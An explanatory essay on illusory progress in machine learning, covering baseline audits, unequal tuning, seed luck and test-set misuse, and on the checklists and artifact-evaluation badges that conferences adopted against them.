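# Safeguards against illusory progress in machine learning: what they check, what they achieved and which suit alignment research

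## How published improvements turned out to be illusory

Machine learning researchers mostly judge a new method by whether it scores higher than older methods on a shared test. Illusory progress is a published improvement that disappears once someone makes that comparison fairly. In 2006, the statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that simple methods for sorting data into classes often come so close to sophisticated ones in performance that the difference may be smaller than the uncertainty from sources nobody had accounted for.

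Between 2017 and 2020, several teams measured how much of the reported progress was real. In language modelling, recommendation and image similarity, they found that many reported gains shrank or vanished against carefully tuned older methods. In reinforcement learning, they found that the usual experiments were too small to distinguish a gain from luck. The field has since adopted a range of safeguards. These also matter for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue intended goals and to detect when they do not, because much of it relies on the same kind of comparison.

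### How a paper argues for a new method

Suppose a team has an idea for a better image classifier. The team splits a public dataset into three parts. It trains the model on the *training data*, uses the *validation data* to choose among trained versions, and leaves the *test data* untouched until the end, when it computes the score that goes into the paper. Once a team has used some data to make choices, a score on those data is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do on new examples.

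Before training, the team must also choose the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Good values are hard to guess, so researchers try many. The number they try, or the computation they use to try them, is the *tuning budget*. Each training run also depends on a *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing the seed changes the score a little, or in some fields a lot. The team may end up with dozens of trained models, so it needs a rule for *model selection*, which means choosing the one to report.

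The paper then lists the new score in a table beside the scores of one or more *baselines*, the older or simpler methods that the new one should beat. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on faulty evaluation, describes this comparison on a test set as the usual way of deciding whether a method has merit. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) says that much of the literature prints the better numbers in bold and calls a method better because it has more bold numbers.

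A reader who accepts a table of results infers from the new model's higher score that the new method is better and that the new idea in it is the reason. That inference is valid only if the new model and the baseline were treated equally in everything except the idea, which readers can't check from the scores. One score may come from a month of tuning and the other from a single run at default settings.

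### Irreproducibility and fraud are different problems

A result is *reproducible* if the same code and data give the same result. It is *replicable* if an independent attempt with new data or new code reaches the same conclusion. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms similarly but ties replication to new data, whereas Raff and colleagues also count a rewrite of the code. Older computer science papers often use the two words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of the field's research, swapped its definitions in 2020 to match other sciences, as *Identifying Quality Mersenne Twister Streams For Parallel Stochastic Simulations* (2024) recounts.

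Illusory progress can be reproducible. If a team releases all the code behind an unfair comparison, anyone who runs it will reproduce the same unfair comparison. Raff and colleagues similarly note that results can be reproducible but meaningless because of an error in the experimental setup. Conversely, a real improvement may be impossible to reproduce because the researchers lost the code.

Illusory progress does not require dishonesty. The National Academies list fraud as one cause of failed replications, alongside simple mistakes, methodological errors and bias. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt criticise papers that credit a new design for gains that came from tuning, but they say such a flaw is no reason to condemn the researchers, and admit to some of the habits they criticise. Researchers know their own method best and want it to work, so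 they spend their effort on it. The line between honest error and dishonesty is less clear when a team runs 20 seeds, reports the best and conceals the other 19.

### Four baseline audits

A *baseline audit* is a study that re-runs published methods against properly tuned baselines under equal conditions. Four such audits, in different fields, did the most to show that published improvements could be illusory.

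One of the four concerned deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. A common test around 2017 was Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In a forerunner of the audit, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a standard algorithm that new methods had to beat. They ran it ten times with its best settings, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two random groups of five. On Half-Cheetah, a significance test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a gap at least that wide should turn up less than twice in a thousand tries when both groups come from the same algorithm, as these did. On a second simulated robot, Hopper, the same test gave p = 0.18, which is not significant. The Half-Cheetah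 figure probably overstates the evidence for a difference, since the test covered whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points depend on each other. Still, with five runs in each group, changing the seeds alone can make one algorithm look like two different ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) repeated the demonstration in a larger audit, which made the problem famous. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out that every paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers in the field averaged only their best runs. It also constructs an example in which two algorithms with equal true performance differed "significantly" over five seeds each (p = 0.031). A test with a 5% error rate produces such a false positive about once in 20 comparisons of equally good algorithms, so false positives will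 accumulate in a field that publishes its successes.

Baseline results depended on implementation and tuning as well as random seeds. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO on Half-Cheetah. According to Liao and colleagues' summary, the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and the next best earned 500. A researcher can therefore appear to beat TRPO fourfold without a new idea by using a weaker implementation as the baseline. An earlier paper had reported an average reward of 1,914 for TRPO, but Islam and colleagues got 3,576 from their own tuned version after the same number of training iterations.

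*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether newer network designs still beat an older one after similar tuning. Language models predict the next word of a text. They are usually scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. New designs had been setting records on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) had reported a perplexity of 65.4, and a design found by automated search, known as NAS (neural architecture search), had reached 62.4. Melis and colleagues applied the same kind of large-scale automatic tuning to both of these designs and to the plain LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997. The LSTM beat both, with a perplexity of 58.3. Scores varied by about 0.4 from run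 to run, so luck cannot explain its four-point lead over the published NAS figure. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported a record on the same data with a well-tuned plain LSTM.

Perplexity did fall in this episode, but the papers mistakenly credited new architectures with gains that careful tuning could get from the old one.

The most systematic audit came from recommender systems, which rank films or products for a user. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) screened 18 recent neural methods and could reproduce only 7. A longer version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), widened the search to 26 papers from six conference series between 2015 and 2018, of which 12 had code and data complete enough to run.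 It tested each neural method on the original paper's datasets and metrics, kept the original best settings in all but one case, and tried 50 settings for every older baseline. Simple, long-known methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, beat 8 of the 12 neural methods. Adding non-neural learned models to the baselines raised that number to 11, and the remaining neural method was clearly better on only one dataset. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues called the result "phantom progress".

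This audit may have favoured the baselines. The team drew on 13 of them, and the best of several will score somewhat higher by luck alone. One of the linear models dates from 2019, too late for the audited papers to have used it. But the neural papers had claimed to advance the state of the art, and some of their methods were clearly beaten. One took almost five days to train on a film-rating dataset, and an older technique that took four minutes beat it on every measure.

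The released code also showed how some of the claims had arisen. In seven of the twelve projects, the researchers had used the test data to choose the number of epochs, or had reported the best test score from any epoch. Several teams had run their baselines at default settings or settings copied from papers on other datasets. Weak baselines then spread, because most later neural papers compared their methods with neural collaborative filtering, a 2017 method that did not consistently beat simple techniques in the audit either.

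*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found much the same in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that one image can be used to find others like it. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a classic training rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and to improve on another classic, the triplet loss, by nearly 50%. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning. They used four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the training data serves in turn as validation data, and averaged ten runs. The newest methods did marginally better than the classics and sometimes only matched them. Much of the claimed progress had come from larger or newer networks, different optimizers and different image processing,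 which researchers had changed along with the training rule. Many had also used no validation set. Musgrave and colleagues also conclude that a paper's theory of why its method does better must be wrong if the method does not do better.

### The faults that recur

These teams found the same few faults in fields that otherwise have little in common. Their figures don't give an overall rate of illusory progress, because no team drew a random sample of machine learning as a whole, and the recommender audit covers only papers whose code would run.

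The most common cause of illusory improvements is unequal tuning, where researchers tune a new method more carefully than its baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this probably their most striking observation. They suspect confirmation bias, but also note that when one training run takes days, researchers are tempted to copy a baseline's settings from an older paper. Liao and colleagues list close parallels in semi-supervised learning, graph neural networks, image generation and domain generalisation (the last from a study known as DomainBed).

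The seven recommender projects and the metric learning papers without a validation set used test data for selection. How much this inflates scores varies. Liao and colleagues report that after whole communities had reused the same popular test sets for a decade, researchers who looked for damage, mostly in classification tasks, found little or none. This is reassuring about the benchmarks, but less so about a single comparison in which the new method's best epoch is chosen on the test data and the baseline's is not.

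Some published improvements in reinforcement learning turned out to be illusory because researchers had run too few seeds. The same problem now affects research on language model reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds on mathematics tests, one of which has only 30 questions.

Missing detail can hide the faults that inflate scores. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that papers usually gave neither the number of epochs nor the rule for stopping, so only the code could show that the test data had been used to choose when to stop training. They lacked adequate code and data for 14 of the 26 papers they examined, and in 10 of those cases the authors never answered their e-mails.

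### Two running examples

Real papers mix these faults, which makes it hard to see what any one remedy would do. Two invented cases separate tuning from luck. In both, a team makes 20 attempts and reports the best. The scores average 80.0, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. If scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

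expected best of n attempts = μ + σ · e(n),

where e(n) depends only on the number of attempts. For 20 attempts e(n) is about 1.87, which gives 80.0 + 0.5 × 1.87 ≈ 80.9. Five attempts would give 80.6, and 39 would give 81.1. A gain of 0.9 points looks modest, but fields compete over less: on one machine translation leaderboard, Liao and colleagues note, 0.14 points on the usual quality score separated first place from second.

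In the *untuned-baseline case*, the 20 attempts are 20 hyperparameter settings, and the settings cause all of the spread. The baseline is equally good and responds to tuning in the same way, but the team ran it at only one setting and got 80.0. The new method's best setting will score 80.9 again with another seed, but the comparison is unfair because the baseline would also reach about 80.9 if the team tried 20 settings for it.

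In the *lucky-run case*, the 20 attempts all use one setting and differ only in their seeds. The team reports the highest test score, 80.9, beside a baseline at 80.0. That score overstates the setting's performance, because chance causes all of the differences between the scores and a run with a new seed would score 80.0 on average.

| | Untuned-baseline case | Lucky-run case |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 attempts | 20 settings | 20 seeds at one setting |
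| Cause of the spread | Settings | Chance |
| Scores in the paper, new method against baseline | 80.9 against 80.0 | 80.9 against 80.0 |
| New method, same code, settings and seed | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Why the gain is illusory | A tuned baseline also reaches 80.9 | A fresh run averages 80.0 |

Suppose a sceptic downloads the released code and runs it with the published settings and seed. The program makes the same random choices and produces the same model, so the score is 80.9 in both cases. Both results are exactly reproducible, but neither is an improvement. (In practice the last digits may differ. Melis and colleagues could not get identical results from the same seed on their graphics processors, and Raff and colleagues trace such differences to rounding in the arithmetic.) *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017), a guide for scientific programmers, therefore recommends fixing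 the seed so that a program's output is repeatable, and also running the program with many other seeds to make sure that the conclusion does not depend on one.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Conferences, publishers and researchers have responded to these faults with five kinds of safeguard. On *reproducibility checklists*, authors declare when they submit a paper whether it contains what others need to repeat the experiments. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019. In *artifact evaluation*, reviewers examine a paper's artifact (its code, data, trained models and instructions) and award badges if it passes. *Fixed-budget benchmarks* give every method the same amount of tuning or computation. *Standard selection rules* set in advance how researchers choose which model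 to report and which data they may use to choose it. *Statistical reporting tools* replace the single best score with an estimate and a margin of error. One such estimate is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

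## Reproducibility checklists at the main conferences

Pineau and colleagues describe the three-part reproducibility programme that NeurIPS started in 2019. Under a new code policy, the organisers expected researchers to release code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require it. They also set up a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers tried to repeat the results of accepted papers. Finally, they had every author complete a checklist when submitting a paper. For experiments, authors declared whether the paper gave the range of hyperparameters considered, how they chose the best values, the number of evaluation runs and the variation in the results. In 2021 NeurIPS merged these items into a broader paper checklist, which also covers ethics and effects on society.

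Other conferences followed. AAAI and IJCAI, which cover all of artificial intelligence, adopted checklists in 2021, and ICML, the other large general machine learning conference, did so in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR, which specialises in deep learning, has only invited authors to add a reproducibility statement, and it leaves many details of the content to them. The language-processing conferences had a reproducibility checklist from 2020, and the programme chairs of one of them, NAACL 2022, then led development of a wider "responsible research" checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for these conferences, names the 2021 NeurIPS checklist as the main model for the wider checklist.

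### What authors have to answer

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS put 16 questions to authors. Four of them bear on whether a comparison is fair:

- Question 5 is whether the paper gives open access to data and code, with instructions for reproducing the main results.
- Question 6 is whether it specifies the training and test details, including the hyperparameters and how the team chose them.
- Question 7 is whether it reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance.
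- Question 8 is whether it describes the computing resources behind each experiment. The guidance adds that authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs.

Most of the others concern matters such as proofs, licences, human subjects and the use of language models.

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable, or not available) and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Reviewers, ethics reviewers and the chairs who oversee them can see the answers, and the final version of the checklist appears with the published paper.

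Answering "no" to a checklist question usually does a submission little harm. NeurIPS calls a "no" perfectly acceptable with a proper justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. It warns that a "no" will be received badly on two points: whether the claims match the paper's contributions, and whether the paper discloses what others need to reproduce the main results. Withholding code is not in itself a reason for rejection unless the code is central to the contribution. The instructions to authors say that reviewers will be asked to weigh the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the handbook from NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers only to "feel free to use" it.

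The language-processing questions are more specific. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to describe their hyperparameter search, including unsuccessful searches, and to name the dataset they used to choose the values. It also asks whether readers can tell if a reported number is a maximum, a mean or a single run. The penalties are stiffer too. Since December 2024, a badly completed checklist can get a paper rejected without review. ACL Rolling Review complains of authors who tick "yes" for everything, even for questions that don't apply to their paper.

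### What authors and reviewers did with the checklists

Pineau and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the papers accepted in 2019, the year of the programme, came with code, up from about half in 2018. It's hard to say how much the checklist contributed to this rise, because the code policy began at the same time and there was no comparison group. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission.

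A link to code also doesn't guarantee that the code is available. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to pick out the link most likely to lead to each paper's code, then tried to download it. For NeurIPS 2025, they found a likely link in 5,066 of 5,290 accepted papers. They could download only 2,999 of these repositories, and 2,608 papers had code for training or testing. When a link didn't lead to the paper's code, most often the address didn't work, but sometimes the language model had mistakenly picked a link to somebody else's software. By this stricter count, the share of papers with code rose from 38% in 2021 to 49% in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 31% to 44% at ICML.

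*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the older language-processing checklist. It found that papers reported more about hyperparameters, validation scores, efficiency and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Careful teams probably write better papers anyway, so the answers themselves may not have affected decisions. Even so, the correlation gives authors a reason to tick "yes" whether or not they have done the work.

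The organisers of EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference, announced in advance that they would publish the checklists of accepted papers, which may have encouraged authors to take more care. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, the Aberdeen NLP Research Group (2026) examined 73,922 responses and classed 44.9% of the justifications for "no" as poor or in bad faith. This figure is probably too high, because the group judged justifications by their length, and a short one such as "theory paper" can be adequate. It is harder to excuse the 6% of checklists in which the answer to a general question contradicted the answer to one of its follow-up questions, as would happen if a team denied using human annotators and then described how it had paid them.

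### Did documentation improve faster after checklists?

Coakley and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, ran the largest test so far of whether checklists changed what papers document. They labelled 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. For each conference, they calculated the share of empirical papers that documented each of seven items, such as the hardware used. They then fitted one trend line to the years before the conference adopted its checklist and another to the years after, which gave 35 pairs of trend lines across the seven items and five conferences.

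If checklists speed up documentation, most of the second trends should be steeper than the first, but only 15 of the 35 were. If checklists made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, 15 or more of the second trends would be steeper 84% of the time (one-sided binomial test, p = 0.84). Coakley and colleagues conclude that checklists did not systematically improve documentation, and that most of the improvement was under way before conferences required anything.

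That conclusion is sound if it means that checklists did not bring a broad, lasting acceleration. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, for several reasons.

The binomial test counts how many trends became steeper but ignores the size of each change. At NeurIPS, the share of papers reporting their hardware grew by 0.81 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.74 points a year afterwards, fast enough to take an item from rare to normal in about five years. The test gives this change the same weight as a barely visible slowdown elsewhere. Hardware was the notable exception in the study, as its trends generally became steeper after checklists were introduced, most of all at NeurIPS. One plausible reason is that hardware is easy to report. A team can name its graphics processors in one sentence, whereas reporting variation across seeds may mean training the model several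 more times.

Five of the seven trends steepened at NeurIPS, which has had a checklist for longer than the other four conferences. On its own, this could easily be chance, since seven coin tosses give five or more heads about 23% of the time. But NeurIPS looks different from the other conferences, where only 10 of 28 trends steepened.

A comparison of slopes can also miss a sudden improvement. For example, the share of papers that document an item might grow by 3 points a year, jump by an extra 15 points in the year of the checklist, and then go on growing by 3 points a year. The checklist would have permanently raised documentation by 15 points, but the comparison would show no effect because the slope is unchanged. If the item were by then so common that there was little room left to grow, the second slope would be flatter and the checklist would appear to have done harm. This may be part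 of why Magnusson and colleagues, who compared levels of reporting before and after, came to a more favourable view. But where documentation is already improving, their approach will show an improvement with or without a checklist.

Nine of the 35 pairs concern items that the conference's checklist never covered. These nine could have been a useful comparison group, because if checklists work, the items on them should improve more than the items left off. All seven ICLR pairs are based on the optional statement, and the later trend at ICML is based on only two years of data.

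The pairs are also not independent. A team that documents its experiments well tends to do so on several items, and the same people submit to several of these conferences, often with the same paper after a rejection. Someone who learned to report hardware for NeurIPS in 2019 probably kept doing it at ICML, in years that the study counts as "before" the ICML checklist. This spillover makes the earlier trends steeper and hides an effect. The dependence also means that the 35 pairs carry less information than 35 independent ones would. Even if they were independent, the test would have needed 23 steeper trends to reach the usual 5% threshold.

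So the data are compatible with checklists having a large effect on one easy item, perhaps a one-off effect on some others, and little effect on the rest. Better documentation is also only a step towards better science. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, points out that most work on checklists measures the quality of reporting, not whether anyone could reproduce the results.

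### Is a self-reported answer worth having?

Critics object that a checklist records only what authors say they did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that somebody who made up their results could tick "yes" on every item, so a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". It cites as evidence a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce the work. But that survey predates the checklists at both conferences, so it shows how little authors disclose when nobody asks them to, which supports using checklists as much as it counts against them.

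The usual reply is that checklists are meant to remind honest researchers of things they might forget, not to catch fraud, and the paper just cited grants that better documentation standards help with honest mistakes. This reply is somewhat persuasive here, because unequal tuning is often an honest mistake. Authors who read a question about tuning early enough might tune the baseline too. But many probably first read the questions on the day of the deadline, when it's too late to run more experiments. ACL Rolling Review urges authors to look at its list early for this reason.

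Checklists may also give reviewers specific statements to hold authors to. The best evidence for this comes from AI reviewers. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had AI agents check the code of 36 papers accepted at a small conference, STAI-X 2026. Their checklist was much more specific than the NeurIPS one. For each table or figure, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output, the running time and how much of the result the released material could reproduce. After human review, the organisers sent authors 20 requests for clarification or repair, all of which referred to something the authors had stated in the checklist.

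Dong and colleagues then reran the audit on the ten papers that had received requests, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents called for action from the authors in 58.1% of assessments with completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. Much of that difference presumably comes from authors explaining a limitation in advance, such as data they could not share. Nobody established which calls were right, though, so the lower rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed faults.

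The agents with the checklist missed at least one fault. One paper directed readers to a script that assembles a table from saved results, and all three of these agents ran only that script. An agent with a blank checklist went back to the data and found that the code that generated them used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Another paper promised a script that was missing. All three agents with the checklist asked for it, while one with a blank checklist noticed the gap and let it pass. A declaration can thus reveal that promised material is missing, but it also lets authors choose where the reviewer looks.

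*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial at NeurIPS that offered authors an assistant, a language model that compared their checklist answers with the manuscript before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and about as many said they would revise the paper or the checklist in response. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. The respondents were volunteers rating their own experience, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how the assistant would do if it were compulsory.

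In an adversarial test, the team also rewrote the checklist justifications but left the manuscripts unchanged. The assistant's evaluations became more favourable, as Dong and colleagues note. This is a serious problem for using such a tool to screen papers, since the easiest way to get a better evaluation is to write better justifications. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a stronger model that reads only the manuscript still can't verify whether the experiments took place as described.

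As a compromise, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors attach the logs their software already records during training, and that reviewers compare these with the paper. The logs can reveal a hand-picked result if authors submit all of them. It is also much harder to submit a false log by accident than to answer "yes" wrongly on a checklist.

### The two running examples on a checklist

If they answered truthfully, the teams in the untuned-baseline and lucky-run cases could fill in their checklists roughly as follows. The last row comes from the language-processing checklist and the others from the NeurIPS one.

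| Question | Untuned-baseline case | Lucky-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Are the hyperparameters and the way of choosing them in the paper? | Yes: best of 20 settings for the new method, one setting for the baseline | Yes: one setting throughout |
| Are there error bars? | Yes: repeated runs of the best setting barely differ | Yes: standard deviation of 0.5 across 20 seeds. Or no: too expensive |
| Is the computation in the paper? | Yes: 20 runs for the new method, one for the baseline | Yes: 20 runs |
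| Is it clear whether the score is a maximum, a mean or a single run? | Yes: a single run at the best setting | Yes: the maximum of 20 runs |

Both teams pass, because authors report whether the information is in the paper, and neither checklist requires the comparison to be fair. The NeurIPS guidance mentions baselines only once, in an instruction to provide scripts that reproduce the baseline results as well as the authors' own, and a script that reproduces the untuned baseline satisfies that instruction.

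The error bars even make the untuned-baseline case look more convincing. The seed hardly matters there, so a reviewer sees a gain of 0.9 points with tiny error bars and rightly rules out luck, but the gain comes from the difference in tuning.

Truthful answers are more useful in the lucky-run case. A reviewer who knows that 80.9 is the highest of 20 runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 can use the formula for the expected best of n attempts in reverse. The best of 20 should lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the average is probably close to 80.9 − 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 80.0, which is the baseline's score. The gain disappears without anyone running any code. If the team answers "no" on error bars and pleads the cost, the reviewer can't do this sum, and the NeurIPS instructions give that very excuse as an example of a proper justification. (It would be an odd excuse from a team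 that had already run 20 seeds, but a reviewer would have to read the answer about computation to notice.)

A reviewer cannot correct for an untuned baseline with a calculation. The checklist shows that one method was tried with 20 settings and the other with one, which is a good reason for suspicion. But some methods hardly improve with tuning, so only an experiment can show how much the baseline would gain from another 19 settings. The reviewer has to ask the authors to tune the baseline and report the result, and the authors need the time and computation to do this before the decision.

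## Artifact evaluation and badges

Artifact evaluation goes further than a checklist because other researchers run the authors' code and check whether it does what the paper describes. Papers that pass carry one or more badges on their first page. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE ran the first artifact evaluation in 2011, and the practice is now routine in software engineering, programming languages, security and computer systems.

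### What each badge certifies

The ACM standardised its badges in 2017 and now has five. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes all five. sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for systems conferences, gives the ACM's wording for three.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the artifact in a public archive, with a link and a unique identifier |
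| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifact is documented, consistent with the paper, complete and runnable, and includes evidence of verification and validation |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifact goes well beyond minimal functionality, so that others can easily reuse and adapt it |
| Results Reproduced | Someone other than the authors has obtained the main results, partly by using the authors' artifact |
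| Results Replicated | An independent team has obtained the main results with an artifact of its own, built from the paper's description |

These definitions leave a lot to each committee's judgment. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), who have chaired evaluations at EuroSys, a large systems conference, point out in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that the ACM asks for a complete artifact, yet many conferences, including EuroSys, give the Functional badge to anything with a minimal working example. The ACM also says that a Reproduced result must come from a "subsequent study". Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) note in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* that researchers disagree about whether a committee's own re-run counts as one. In practice, committees award the badge based on their own re-runs.

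A Replicated badge now requires a separate study, so a committee can't award it after a few weeks of checking. Two conferences, PPoPP and CGO, awarded Replicated badges during their evaluations in 2020, presumably because the ACM had not yet swapped the meanings of "Replicated" and "Reproduced". Those badges are probably equivalent to today's Reproduced badges.

### From submission to decision

EuroSys invites authors to submit an artifact once it has accepted their paper. Authors choose which badges to apply for and attach an appendix that lists the necessary hardware and software, the main claims the artifact supports, and the experiments behind each claim. In the fall cycle of EuroSys 2025, they had 13 days to do this.

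Three or four evaluators then examine each artifact independently. Most are graduate students or early-career researchers who nominated themselves. They spend the first week "kicking the tires", which means checking that they have everything they need to run the artifact. They can message the authors anonymously about problems. Next they run the experiments and compare the output with the paper. The authors see each review as soon as the evaluator submits it, and can repair the artifact until the deadline. Finally, the evaluators agree on a decision for each badge. In that cycle they had 20 days from submission to decision, and the authors then had four days to archive the artifact and finish the paper.

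Keahey and colleagues report that practitioners disagree about whether evaluators should debug an artifact or only judge it. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rubric, meant for both AI agents and people, that limits what evaluators may repair. They may install missing packages, correct file paths and change settings that don't affect the meaning of the experiment. If they have to alter the algorithm, the model, the metric or the core data processing, the artifact can't earn a Functional or Reusable badge.

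Evaluators disagree even with a rubric. When two members of Wu's team applied a draft rubric to 24 artifacts, they chose the same final badge for only 13. They differed, for example, on whether the Functional badge requires a full reproduction or just a representative run. After a third member settled the disputed cases and the team clarified the rules, the two reviewed the same artifacts again and agreed on all of them. This agreement is weak evidence that the final rubric is reliable, because they had already worked through the difficult cases.

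Most artifacts pass evaluation. SPLASH, a programming languages conference, tells authors that almost all artifacts earn at least one badge, and *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) notes that most get the badges their authors requested. The pass rate is high partly because authors can fix problems during evaluation, which also improves the artifacts. Reproduced is the hardest of the usual badges to get. Between 2021 and 2025, EuroSys awarded 161 Available, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced badges.

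### Badges in machine learning

Two conferences that combine machine learning and systems research, MLSys and the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS), use the ACM scheme. Both offered the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges in 2026. At MLSys, which covers the hardware and software that run machine learning, participation was optional, and the *Call for Artifact Evaluations* specifies that the outcome has no effect on a paper's acceptance. According to ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation*, authors could apply for all three badges, for Available and Functional, or for Functional and Reproduced. The last combination is for artifacts that authors can show to evaluators but can't make public.

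According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) gives its own badges to papers that make their data or code available or that have been independently reproduced. It has also created a track for papers that publish and validate a new implementation of an earlier JAIR article, which gives researchers a reason to do such work.

NeurIPS and ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences, have no artifact evaluation, and neither appoints a committee to run submitted code. D'Elia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that machine learning conferences in general had no artifact evaluation, which is too broad a description of the field today, and mentioned the reproducibility challenge as the nearest thing. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS tells reviewers that they are welcome, but not required, to read any code that authors submit. ICML says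 it considers code availability in its decisions, but also lets reviewers ignore the supplementary material.

### What a badge predicts

Most of the evidence on badges comes from research on software engineering and programming languages, where artifacts are usually tools rather than trained models. This evidence may not fully apply to machine learning, where rerunning an experiment can take days on expensive processors.

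The largest study, by Winter's team, examined 3,650 articles published between 2011 and 2020 and found that artifacts with an Available badge were more likely to stay available. The team could not find a working link for 3 of the 754 articles with the badge (0.4%), and two of those three were false alarms. Among articles that linked to an artifact but had no Available badge, the figure was 9.7%. Some of this gap is due to age, since the badge dates only from 2017 and older links have had longer to break. But the badge probably helps too, because authors must use a permanent archive to get it. About 23% of links to institutional websites were broken, compared with 1% of links that used a permanent identifier.

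Badges did little for a paper's visibility. Winter and colleagues compared citations separately for each conference and year, 64 in all, and found a significant difference in only two. Both were between short papers with an unbadged artifact and short papers with no artifact. Each comparison involved few papers and the team corrected strictly for multiple testing, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that machine learning and computer vision papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without. However, they studied code rather than badges, and the gap may exist because stronger groups are more likely to release code.

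It is also unclear whether evaluated artifacts are more useful to others. In Winter's data, other teams linked to 48 evaluated artifacts and 40 unevaluated ones, but 138 papers linked to the unevaluated artifacts and 61 to the evaluated ones.

Badged artifacts still have faults. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) looked for signs of poor reproducibility in papers that apply language models to programming tasks. Even in 2024 and 2025, badged papers often failed to state which versions of other software their artifacts needed, or lacked a stable way to run the experiments. An artifact that doesn't specify these versions may work during the evaluation but stop working when one of the programs it depends on changes.

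Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) found in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* that only 14 of 100 artifacts from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, fully reproduced their papers' results. Of the 1,372 research papers ICSE published from 2015 to 2024, 796 had an accessible artifact that included something to run. The researchers took a random sample of 100 of these artifacts, stratified by year, and spent about 650 hours on them. Only 40 ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all.

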